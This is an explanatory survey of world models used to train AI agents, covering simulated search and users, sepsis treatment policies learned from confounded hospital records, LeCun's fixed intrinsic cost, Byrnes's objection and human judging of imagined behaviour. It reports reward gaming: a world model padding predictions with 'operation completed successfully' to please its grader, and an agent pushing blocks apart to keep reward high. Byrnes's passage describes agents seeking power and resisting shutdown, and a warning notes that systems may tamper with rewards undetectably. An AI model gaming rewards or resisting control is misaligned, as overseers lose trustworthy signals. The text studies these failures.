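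On a real search test, this training raised a smaller agent's score for correct items from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent trained with a live search engine for the same 60 steps reached 45.6. The simulated results left out details by design, so the first agent learned to open more pages, and its average rose from 2.5 to 4.0 per task. The average for the agent trained on the live engine fell to 1.5, because real search results often contained enough information. Opening more pages helped on this test but could waste time on simple questions.

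The world model also learned to exploit its reward. Another language model graded its predictions during training, and the world model began to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully" that raised its grade without making the predictions more accurate. The researchers responded by basing a tenth of the reward on fixed checks and having the grader compare predictable content with the real reply exactly. Without such measures, an agent could train in an environment that reports success too often.

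*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, describes another case in which simulated practice outperformed real practice, this time on a set of office tasks. The method, Simia-RL, uses one language model as both environment and judge, and may have done better because its feedback was more consistent. The survey also warns that text simulators, like other world models, are weak in unfamiliar situations.

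### Computer screens and research experiments

Work on desktop software has so far often used world models to choose actions rather than to train policies. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a Word, Excel or PowerPoint window will change, first in words and then as an image, so that an agent can compare actions before taking one. A world model may add little if the agent has good instructions, as the title of *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model When Conditioned on Tutorials* (2026) indicates.

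The case for training in a model is stronger when each real attempt takes a lot of resources. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues that the resources needed to carry out actions limit agents in fields such as machine-learning engineering, where one attempt may require training a network. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) replaces these training runs with a language model's prediction of the result, and acknowledges that training the agent then improves the predicted score instead of the true one.

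Its method, WMRL, uses some real runs to fit a curve that converts predicted scores into real ones. The curve never reverses the order of two predictions, so it can correct exaggerated scores but not a wrong ranking. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) instead runs a few of the proposals with the highest predicted scores and adds the outcomes to the records that the world model reads. This seems sensible, because the highest predictions are the most likely to be overestimates.

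### Environments written as program code

A language model can also write a program that acts as the environment. EnvScaler, which *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) cites, builds practice environments for software tools this way. Such a program is not a learned world model, even though a learned model wrote it, because its rules are fixed rather than trained to fit recordings.

The difference matters most when the environment must keep track of facts. If a bank account holds £100 and the agent transfers £30, a correct program stores £70 and reports that balance every time. A language model simulating the account may write £70 at first and £100 twenty steps later. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, call this silent state drift and warn that it corrupts the reward.

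A program can be wrong too. If it doesn't check for sufficient funds, an agent may learn to spend money it doesn't have. But the mistake is the same on every run, and an engineer can find it in the code and fix it. Programs are limited because someone, or some model, has to anticipate every kind of reply, which is feasible for a bank transfer but not for the whole web. The fictional search worlds compromise by storing facts in a database and using a language model to write the pages.

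### Simulated users

Many agents also have to deal with people, whose behaviour no fixed program captures well. The usual substitute is a language model told to play a customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 airline and retail tasks, using the same customer-service agent throughout.

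The simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulators tended to give all the relevant details at once and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people, but it did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

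The choice of user simulator affects training as well as testing. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant against different simulated users and asked 283 people to compare the assistants. When a language model role-played the user, people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time, no better than chance, although its reward had risen during training. When the simulator had instead learned from real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time.

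A larger role-playing model did not help, but a larger simulator trained on human messages did. Suh and colleagues also found that assistants trained with role-players did much worse with the simulator trained on human messages, while the assistant trained with that simulator also worked with the role-players. Developers could use this kind of test to look for problems before asking people to take part.

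Training a simulator on human messages is not always enough to make it act like a person. In the customer-service study, UserLM-8B, which was trained this way, resembled people less than most of the general-purpose models did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its trouble following the detailed instructions for each customer's role. The simulator in the other study only had to pursue a broad aim in an open conversation.

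The customer-service tasks also had a hand-written reward, which checked whether the final database entry was correct. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Even with perfectly realistic customers, an agent trained on that reward would learn to produce the right database entry, which is only part of what the customers wanted.

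## Treatment policies learned from hospital records

A robot can try a learned grasp on a real cup and train on the failure, but a hospital can't let a half-trained policy choose drug doses, because a bad dose could kill a patient. Researchers therefore train treatment policies on records of what doctors have already done and how their patients fared. Doctors chose those treatments partly because of how they expected the patients to fare, so even with more records, a difference in outcomes between two treatments may come from differences between the patients who received them.

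Much of this research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, the standard treatment is to give fluids into a vein until blood pressure stops improving. If the pressure is still too low, doctors start vasopressors, drugs that raise it by narrowing the blood vessels. More than 40% of patients who reach that stage, called septic shock, die in hospital. Doctors still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors, so a policy that copied what doctors do might not be the best.

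### How a helpful drug can look harmful

Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients, half of them severely ill. Doctors gave a drug to most of the severely ill patients and few of the mildly ill ones.

| | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 900 | 540 (60%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 95 (95%) | 900 | 810 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 635 (63.5%) | 1,000 | 850 (85%) |

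The drug raises survival by 20 percentage points in severe cases and 5 in mild ones. But if the records leave out severity, a model trained on them will predict 63.5% survival with the drug and 85% without it. Severity is a confounder because it affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

A policy trained inside that model learns never to give the drug. Its predicted survival is 85%, but its real survival would be 65%, the average of 40% for severe cases and 90% for mild ones. The doctors achieved about 74%, and giving everyone the drug would have achieved 77.5%. Of every 2,000 patients, 185 more would die under the policy than under the doctors whose decisions it learned from.

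Most of the defences that work against other model errors fail here. Ten times as many records would give the same two percentages more precisely, and the models in an ensemble would all produce them. New records from the same hospital would also match, because 63.5% of treated patients there do survive. A penalty for unusual actions has little effect because doctors withheld the drug from half of all patients. Dreamer 4's developers could avoid a misleading link by hiding the player's task from the world model, but hiding information would not help here because the error comes from information already missing from the records.

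### The AI Clinician

The best-known sepsis policy learned from records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used 17,083 intensive-care admissions from a Boston teaching hospital and split as much as 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps. Each step had 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and earlier illnesses. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 patient states. The researchers divided the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions.

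The patient model is a table of counts. If 40 patients in one state received the same combination of doses, and 10 of them were in a second state four hours later, the table gives that change a probability of 25%. The reward is 100 points if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies.

Komorowski and colleagues found the policy by policy iteration, a form of dynamic programming that does not use gradients. The algorithm calculates the long-run value of every state under the current policy, switches each state to the action with the highest value, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The result is the best possible policy for the table of transition probabilities, so any fault in the policy comes from the table or the reward, and better training would not remove it.

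The researchers then tested the policy against records of 79,073 admissions to other US hospitals. On a scale from −100 to 100, they estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. The policy generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30%.

Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. This is not direct evidence of benefit, because the harmful policy in the example would pass the same test. Among patients whose doctors withheld the drug, as that policy recommends, 85% survived, compared with 63.5% of the others.

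### Judging a policy from old records

The estimated values came from importance sampling, which reweights old records to resemble what a new policy would have done. At each step, the method multiplies a patient's weight by the new policy's probability of choosing the action the doctor took, divided by the doctors' probability of choosing it.

For the test, Komorowski and colleagues had the policy choose its recommended action 99% of the time. If doctors give the recommended dose half the time, each match multiplies a patient's weight in the estimate by 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. The other 24 actions share the remaining 1%, so if the doctor took one that doctors choose 10% of the time, the weight is multiplied by only about 0.004. Over 14 steps, roughly the average length of a record, only about one patient in 16,000 would match at every step, with a weight of about 14,000. A few patients can therefore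 determine most of the estimate.

Importance sampling also needs to know why doctors made their choices. In the drug example, doctors left 10% of severe cases and 90% of mild cases untreated. To evaluate the policy of never treating, the method gives each untreated severe case a weight of 1 / 0.1 = 10 and each untreated mild case a weight of 1 / 0.9 = 1.11. The estimated survival is then

(40 × 10 + 810 × 1.11) / (100 × 10 + 900 × 1.11) = 65%

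which is correct. If the records omit severity, every untreated patient gets the same weight and the estimate is 85%. The test then repeats the patient model's mistake, and the harmful policy looks better than the doctors.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues pointed out a warning sign of this kind in the published results. A policy of giving no drugs at all scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model that Komorowski and colleagues had built. They argued that when a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors but barely affects the score of a policy that would have acted differently.

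Komorowski and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the score for giving no drugs reflects only the healthiest patients, but argued that their own policy hadn't merely exploited this bias. A policy that had would mostly recommend no drugs, whereas theirs recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This fairly answers the charge that the AI Clinician learned to neglect patients, but it doesn't establish that the score of 84.5 is accurate. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that judging a policy from old records is very difficult.

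Jeter and colleagues also complained that there was no evidence the table of probabilities fitted the data. In response, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' usual decisions. The predicted mortality was 22.47%, almost identical to the actual 22.5%. However, this test can't reveal errors about what would happen under different decisions. The misleading model in the drug example would do just as well on it. Doctors there treat half the patients, so the model predicts an overall survival of (63.5 + 85) / 2 = 74.25%, which is exactly right.

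Another criticism is that four-hour steps are too long for vasopressors, which act almost at once. Suppose a patient's hourly blood pressure readings are 75, 50, 75 and 80, and a doctor started a vasopressor when the pressure fell to 50. The four-hour average is 70, above the usual target of 65, so the record shows a patient with normal pressure who received a vasopressor and did well. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data.

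The critics' experiment is less convincing. Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their version recommended no treatment. But their version used one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. Komorowski and colleagues objected that one patient in a different model is weak evidence about the original.

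They also pointed out that the AI Clinician chooses only among actions that doctors took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This restriction prevents wild recommendations, but it would not have prevented the mistake in the example, because doctors there withheld the drug from 10% of severe cases. Komorowski and colleagues described the system as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients and said that it first needed prospective testing, on new patients as they receive care.

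### Neural patient models

Later researchers replaced the table with neural networks and trained policies in them by gradient methods. In *medDreamer*, Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025) adapted Dreamer to the records of 21,233 sepsis patients. Their world model accounts for the time since each measurement and for which measurements are missing, since doctors order more tests when they are worried. They first trained the policy on real records extended by 10 imagined steps, then on imagined rollouts of 15 steps. The reward combines survival with changes in blood lactate and in a standard organ failure score, with weights that clinicians chose.

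Xu and colleagues estimate that the policy would reduce mortality from 23.44% to 14.25%. That is a reduction of 9.19 percentage points, but the paper's introduction gives it as 11.19, and 14.25% lies just below the paper's 95% confidence interval of 14.6% to 17.5%. The estimation method is a more basic problem. They measured how mortality varied with the expected return of the doctors' actions, then read off the mortality at the new policy's higher expected return. If confounding makes the expected return too high, the estimated mortality will be too low.

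In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to treat sepsis. Their system, SepsisAgent, proposes several doses, uses a neural patient model to predict the response to each, and then chooses one. It learned first from examples and then by reinforcement learning in the patient model. People wrote much of the objective, including penalties for breaking treatment guidelines, for example by failing to start vasopressors when blood pressure stays below 65 after fluids.

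SepsisAgent followed the guidelines in 98% of its decisions, compared with 95% for the doctors. Under a stricter set of rules not used in training, it also made fewer extreme dosing errors (0.22%, compared with 0.54% for the doctors). These checks help catch obviously dangerous advice, but they measure agreement with written rules, and nobody knows how the patients would have fared under SepsisAgent's treatment decisions.

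The same study's estimates of benefit depend heavily on the estimation method. Wu and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose language model, access to the patient model without further training. By one method, its score fell from 8.17 to 4.05, below the doctors' 5.06. By another, it rose from 9.09 to 10.01, almost twice the doctors' 5.27. The results for SepsisAgent are more encouraging, since it scored about twice as high as the doctors by all three methods. However, all three rely on the same records, so they all lack any information missing from them.

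A patient model isn't causal just because its predictions depend on treatment. *EHRWorld* (2026) describes its simulation of patients under successive treatments as "fully causal". The review *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) treats treatment-dependent predictions as associations unless the researchers also address confounding and state their assumptions.

Associations are enough to answer some questions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, trained a patient model on 80% of the 364,627 patients in a hospital database and used it to study beds and staffing instead of drug doses. They state that the model learns what happens under past patterns of care, not what treatments cause. They asked how much less time urgent tasks would wait if staff always dealt with them first. With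 few staff, the total wait for urgent tasks fell by 15.8 hours per patient in the simulation and by 15.0 hours in a replay of real patients' records. Routine tasks wait longer under this rule. They did not use the simulation to predict whether shorter waits would save lives, which would be a causal question.

### What the remedies require

The most direct remedy is to record the hidden cause. If the data include severity, a model can predict survival separately for severe and mild cases, and its predictions then show the drug's benefit. Richer models can also use information that a small set of states leaves out. Li and colleagues compared patients who were all receiving support for one organ. Those who had just got worse were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be free of support a day later than those who had just improved from needing support for two organs. The neural model predicted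 a gap of 6.4 points. Two simpler models with a handful of states predicted no gap, because their states did not record whether a patient had just improved or got worse.

But describing patients in more detail requires more data. The AI Clinician's training set had roughly 200,000 four-hour steps for 18,750 combinations of state and action, an average of about ten each. Adding one yes-or-no variable to every state would halve that average to five, and Komorowski and colleagues had already discarded transitions that appeared fewer than five times. Neural networks can handle more detail with the same data because what they learn from one patient also applies to similar patients.

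Some causes may never be recorded, such as a doctor's impression that a patient looks worse than the measurements indicate, but they can still leave traces. Fan and colleagues cite a study of 272 common laboratory tests. For 86% of them, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with survival, regardless of the result. A model can use such traces, but they are an imperfect substitute for the doctor's reasons.

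Another approach is to state the causal assumptions and calculate what follows from them. In the drug example, half of all patients are severe, so survival if everyone were treated is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 95% = 77.5%, and if no one were, 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65%. The g-formula extends this calculation to a series of treatments. Fan and colleagues point out that an imagined rollout carries out the same calculation by random sampling, but gives the effect of treatment only under certain conditions:

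- The recorded treatment must be the same as the one under study. "Fluids" covering several different products could break this condition.
- Among patients with the same recorded history, the doctor's choice must be unrelated to how each patient would have fared under each option. A hidden cause such as severity breaks this condition.
- Doctors must sometimes have chosen each option for each kind of patient. If they had treated all 1,000 severe cases, the records would contain nothing about leaving such patients untreated.

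The model's predictions must also be accurate wherever the rollout goes. Researchers can check the last condition in the list by counting. CaMeWM, a system that Fan and colleagues describe, considers only treatments that doctors have used in patients with similar histories, so it cannot find a better treatment that nobody has tried. The condition about hidden causes is harder to check because analyzing the same records cannot confirm it.

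Researchers can calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain a result. One measure of this strength is the E-value, R + √(R(R − 1)), where R is the ratio of the two death rates. In the drug example, 36.5% of treated patients and 15% of untreated patients died, so R is 2.43 and the E-value is about 4.3. A hidden cause could account for the drug's apparent harm if it were at least 4.3 times as common among treated patients and made death at least 4.3 times as likely. Severity meets both conditions, since severe cases are nine times as common among the treated and at least six times as likely to die. The result is therefore fragile, but the E-value can't be used to calculate the drug's true effect.

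A randomised trial avoids the problem even if nobody knows what the hidden cause is. If chance decides who gets the drug, about half of each group will be severe cases, and survival will be close to 77.5% and 65%. A trial would need about 200 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. For the same chance of detecting an improvement of only two percentage points, which would still save many lives, it would need about 7,000 per group. Doctors also can't ethically withhold a treatment they believe a patient needs, so trials are limited to questions they are unsure about. The best blood pressure target in sepsis is one of these, and Komorowski and colleagues noted in 2019 that a trial of lower targets was under way.

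The natural trial of a learned policy would randomly assign patients to usual care or to care in which doctors see the policy's recommendations. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes an interactive tool that shows clinicians the AI Clinician's recommendations. A doctor can notice that a patient is sicker than the records show and overrule the advice, so such a trial would measure the combined performance of the doctor and the policy. Its result might not hold for a retrained policy or for doctors who trusted the policy more.

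Evidence of this kind is scarce. Fan and colleagues screened 1,455 publications and found only 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model. Most of the work they reviewed relied on old records, dealt with a single task or had not reached patients. One policy that did reach patients, RL-DITR, learned to adjust insulin doses using a learned patient model. It was tested in a small feasibility trial in people with type 2 diabetes, published in 2023. Insulin dosing is an easier starting point than sepsis treatment because blood sugar responds within hours and can be measured many times in each patient, while each sepsis patient's survival provides only one result.

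## Fixed objectives or human judgement as the source of goals

A model that correctly predicted every effect of every treatment on a patient would still not determine which treatment is better. Suppose it predicts that 80% of patients will survive with treatment A and 77% with treatment B, but that 25% of A's survivors will need lifelong dialysis, compared with 5% of B's. The AI Clinician's reward, 100 points for survival and −100 for death, gives A an average of 60 points and B an average of 54. If the reward also subtracts 50 points for lifelong dialysis, the averages become 50 and 52, and a policy trained on it would choose B. The 50-point penalty is a judgement about how bad dialysis is compared with death, so more records of treatments and outcomes can't establish whether it is right.

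Asking people about ordinary cases may not show which goal they have either. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which a train driver can stay on a track with several people on it or switch to a track with one. The goal could be to harm as few people as possible, or never to steer the train at anyone. Switching satisfies both goals if the other track is empty, and staying satisfies both if the current track has fewer people. A reward model trained only on such cases could learn either goal. The two conflict only when the current track has more people and the other track isn't empty, which might never happen in the recordings.

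In imitation learning, which openpilot's training uses, the goal comes from what people did. Another proposal is for designers to write down a goal that training never changes. A third is for people to judge behaviour simulated in the world model, so that a reward model can learn from their judgements.

### Costs that the designers fix

The best-known version of the first proposal comes from Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer who was then at Meta and New York University. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sketched an agent whose world model, critic and actor all learn, while the basic source of its goals stays fixed. The agent tries to keep a number called the energy low. The energy works like a reward with the sign reversed, and for a situation s it is

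C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s) + v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

- The IC terms are the intrinsic cost. Designers write them, and training never changes them. LeCun's examples for a robot include excessive force, dangerous heat and a low battery. He also suggests social terms, such as a lower cost when people praise the robot and a higher one when they are in pain.
- The TC terms are the critic. They are learned predictions of future intrinsic cost, so they do the job of a value function.
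- The weights u and v come from a module called the configurator, which adjusts the agent for each task.

To plan, the actor proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts the resulting situations, and the agent adds up their costs. Gradients show how changing each action would affect the total, and the actor adjusts the actions to lower it. The agent carries out the first action or the first few, observes the result and plans again. This process backpropagates through the world model to change the planned actions instead of the policy's parameters.

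For example, suppose a robot has to open a drawer by 10 cm, and the world model predicts 2 cm of movement for each unit of force, a. With equal weights on the square of the remaining distance and the square of the force, the total cost is (10 − 2a)² + a². Its gradient is 10a − 40, so planning settles on a force of 4, which opens the drawer by 8 cm. If the configurator makes the weight on force six times as large and the world model stays the same, planning settles on a force of 2 and the drawer opens by only 4 cm.

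Planning takes many passes through the world model, so LeCun proposes training a fast policy to copy the plans, much as MuZero's network learns to copy the results of its search. If planning produced a force of 4 in some situation, training moves the policy's output for that situation towards 4. The policy can then act without planning, or give the planner a good starting point. LeCun compares the two modes to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast and slow thinking.

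The critic learns from a memory of past situations and their intrinsic costs. In the simplest version, training takes the situation at one time, τ, and the intrinsic cost a little later, at τ + δ, and reduces the squared error

[IC(s at time τ + δ) − TC(s at time τ)]²

A robot whose battery often runs out an hour after it leaves the charger would learn to assign a penalty to leaving, even though the battery is still full at that point.

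LeCun never trains the intrinsic cost, to prevent a collapse in behaviour or a drift towards bad behaviour. The danger is real because gradient descent could reduce a trainable cost most easily by making it zero everywhere. He also argues that an objective is easier to write than a complete set of behaviours and holds up better when conditions change, because the agent can look for a new way to meet it.

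Fixing the terms of the intrinsic cost gives only partial protection. The configurator can still change their weights, and a penalty for causing pain has no effect while its weight is zero. The intrinsic cost also takes its input from a learned perception module. If further training changes how that module represents people, the same formula may no longer measure their pain.

### Robots that plan towards a picture

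Researchers at Meta, including LeCun, have since built the predictive part of this design. Their models use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a compressed representation of the missing or future part of a video instead of its pixels. The representation can therefore leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of each leaf on a tree.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a 300-million-parameter world model on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The recordings included failures as well as successes, and training used no rewards or success labels.

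A person gives the robot a task by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The planner samples 800 possible actions, predicts the representation that each would lead to, and measures how far each prediction is from the representation of the photograph. It then samples again near the best actions, for ten rounds in all, and carries out the resulting action. Assran and colleagues ran this on Franka arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a behaviour-cloned policy that also accepts goal images. The table gives success rates in per cent, with ten trials per task in each laboratory.

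| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up and place a box | 10 | 65 |

These are good results for robots with no practice in the two laboratories, but for the last two tasks people supplied pictures of the object in the gripper and near its destination, in addition to the goal photograph. The software switched between the three pictures after a fixed number of steps. People therefore chose the order of the subtasks, as they did in Dreamer 4's list of prompts. Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. Each action took 16 seconds to plan, so picking up and placing an object took about five minutes. They suggest speeding up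 planning by training a policy in the model's imagination, as LeCun had proposed.

V-JEPA 2 uses a much simpler cost function than LeCun's agent, scoring only the last predicted situation instead of adding up the costs of every one. Two plans that end in the same picture therefore score the same, even if one involves a collision on the way. A goal photograph also can't express a request to be gentle, and Assran and colleagues acknowledge that language may be a more natural way to state a goal.

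A larger model predicts better but doesn't remove these limits. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained a series of world models with up to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell along a regular curve as they used more computing power, and models with lower error were better at planning. On real arms, larger models were more successful at grasping, lifting and placing objects, while those with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. The goal was still to minimise the distance to a single photograph.

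That distance can be misleading. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a planner that divides each image into 256 patches and weights them equally. If a cup covers four patches and the robot's arm covers 40, the arm counts ten times as much as the cup, assuming each patch differs from the goal by the same amount. A plan that gets only the arm into the right position could then score better than one that gets only the cup into the right position. The paper proposes learning the cost of a plan instead of using the raw distance. This makes sense for moving a cup, but it also means that the goal is in the trained part of the system instead of the fixed part.

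Longer tasks may need the hierarchy of world models that LeCun also proposed. *H-JEPA* (2026) describes a stack of them, each covering a longer time scale than the one below. The results from V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA support LeCun's ideas about prediction and planning. Neither system has an intrinsic cost or critic, so the results don't test his idea about the source of goals.

### Byrnes's objection

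Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost. He points out that LeCun describes the social terms in only a few phrases, and that several other terms work against human control. If a robot's costs rise when its battery runs low, and it predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own power supply. Terms for avoiding pain and satisfying curiosity create similar incentives.

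Byrnes argues that removing those three terms would not be enough. An agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and almost any ambitious goal, such as designing a better solar cell, is easier to achieve if the agent has more resources and is not switched off. He says people with these drives are often good colleagues because they also have other drives, including kindness, and that no one has worked out how to write those as a cost.

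Byrnes shows the difficulty by filling in the missing detail himself. People could watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Designers would train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it and add it to the intrinsic cost. An agent could then get nearly perfect scores by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin, so that they felt joy and thanked it constantly. Byrnes doesn't claim that an agent would necessarily do this, only that the design gives no strong reason to expect otherwise.

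The example depends on the rating network judging scenes correctly and the critic judging plans correctly, even when those scenes and plans are unlike any in their training. Planning makes errors in either network more likely to matter, because it searches for whatever has the lowest predicted cost. In a milder example, the agent edits videos of happy people and finds a texture that sharply raises the rating network's score.

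This argument concerns agents far more capable than a robot arm that takes 16 seconds to choose a movement, and it rests on Byrnes's guess about how the social terms would work. He accepts that some solution must exist in principle, since something in human brains produces kindness. But one part of the argument already has experimental support. The Doom agent had no general intelligence, yet it found inputs that its predictor handled badly, because those inputs led to higher scores.

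In *LeCun says making a utility function is intractable*, a user of the forum LessWrong complains that LeCun has not responded to any criticism of the plan, though that is only one person's impression. The post also quotes a partial defence from LeCun's paper. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the environment, and the agent doesn't know the function that produces it. If designers write the cost instead, the function is known and the agent can apply it directly to imagined situations. This removes one source of error, but the designers still have to find the right cost.

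### People judging imagined behaviour

Reddy and colleagues used human judgement instead, in a method called ReQueST. People often recognise bad behaviour more easily than they can define it, so in ReQueST they judge examples of imagined behaviour. The examples can include dangerous behaviour because no one has to carry it out.

The method first trains a world model on recorded experience. It then generates imagined rollouts, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. An ensemble of networks, which serves as the reward model, learns to predict the labels, and each label carries a fixed reward. The cycle of rollouts, labelling and training repeats until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned. An agent acts in the real environment only after this, planning with both models.

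ReQueST doesn't wait for informative rollouts to turn up by chance. It uses gradients to search for four kinds:

- Rollouts on which the networks in the ensemble disagree most. A label here is likely to change what the reward model predicts.
- Rollouts with the highest predicted reward. If the reward model has a flaw that an agent could exploit, these rollouts may show it, and the person can label them as bad.
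- Rollouts with the lowest predicted reward. These show what the model considers unsafe, and provide examples that ordinary behaviour rarely would.
- Rollouts that differ most from those already labelled, whatever their predicted reward. These help early on, when the ensemble's disagreement is not yet a good guide.

One experiment with ReQueST was a navigation task on a square map, with a goal in one corner and a trap near the opposite corner. The agent started near the goal during training and near the trap during testing. ReQueST's reward model learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Two other methods collected labels only for positions the agent had visited. They never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

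Reddy and colleagues designed this task to show differences between the methods. Their search could place the agent anywhere on the map, even in places it could not reach from its starting point, and they expected the search to fail without that freedom. In a car-racing game, by contrast, ReQueST worked best when every imagined step had to follow from the one before. In all these experiments, the person was simulated by a program that always gave the correct label.

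Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the idea with real people. An agent had to find and eat three apples in a simulated arena, seeing only what was in front of it. In one version the arena had no walls, and falling off the edge counted as unsafe. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring carefully to record training data for the world model. Judging short clips generated by the world model took another ten hours of work. For each clip, the judge drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and fell below zero near the edge. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the next 200 had the highest or lowest predicted reward.

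This reduced falls during training by a factor of 3 to 20, depending on the size of the arena, compared with a standard agent that learned by trial and error. Even in its best case, the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. All the falls in ReQueST's training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the recordings of these falls and collected new judgements, the agent was about as safe, probably because people had already marked the area near the edge as bad. ReQueST's agent was safer but performed worse, eating two apples on average while the standard agent ate all three.

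In another version, the standard agent received its reward through the distance between two blocks in the arena, and touching them counted as unsafe. It learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward permanently high, and it ate hardly any apples. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task, because its reward came from people's judgements of the imagined clips.

Human judgement did not remove the need for a hand-written reward. The curves gave a high score for being close to an apple, so the best strategy would have been to stand next to one forever. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, which usually means the agent has eaten the apple. Over the planner's 100 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99, standing beside an apple is worth at most about 63 points, so eating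 it scores higher. But the agent can also earn the bonus by turning away from an apple, if turning makes the predicted reward drop quickly enough.

### Harms that the judges never see

People can judge only what the imagined video shows. If the recordings of a kitchen never include a child, the world model probably won't generate one, and a person may approve a fast swing of the arm that would be dangerous with a child in the room. A video that wrongly shows a safe outcome will mislead a careful person as easily as it misleads a learned judge.

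Some harms happen too late to appear in a short clip. Each clip in the apple experiment covered 50 steps, less than a second of play. That is long enough to show an agent approaching an edge, but not a delivery robot gradually wearing out a floor or a treatment causing side effects months later. Judging those harms would require a different kind of evidence.

Rahtz and colleagues describe other limits of their method. It works best when danger has visible warning signs, such as an approaching edge. A robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor is safe until it lets go, so there are no nearly unsafe states for people to mark. It may be possible to train on dropped plastic cups and hope that what the robot learns also applies to porcelain. The method also needs people who can explore safely, which few can do when flying a helicopter. Finally, people have to recognise the harm. Rahtz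 and colleagues expect that they can in current tasks, but warn that future systems may tamper with their rewards in ways people can't detect.

### Policies that exploit the reward model

A policy trained to maximise a learned reward model's score will tend to exploit that model's systematic errors, even when the world model is perfect.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in language models in 2022. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then selected the answers that the smaller models scored highest. As selection became stronger, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the stand-in's scores rose at first and then fell. When they picked the best of many answers, the stand-in's score followed a simple formula:

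true score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. For example, with α = 2 and β = 0.25, the true score rises to 4 at d = 4 and falls back to 0 at d = 8. The learned score keeps rising over this whole range, so a developer who watched only that score would not see the decline.

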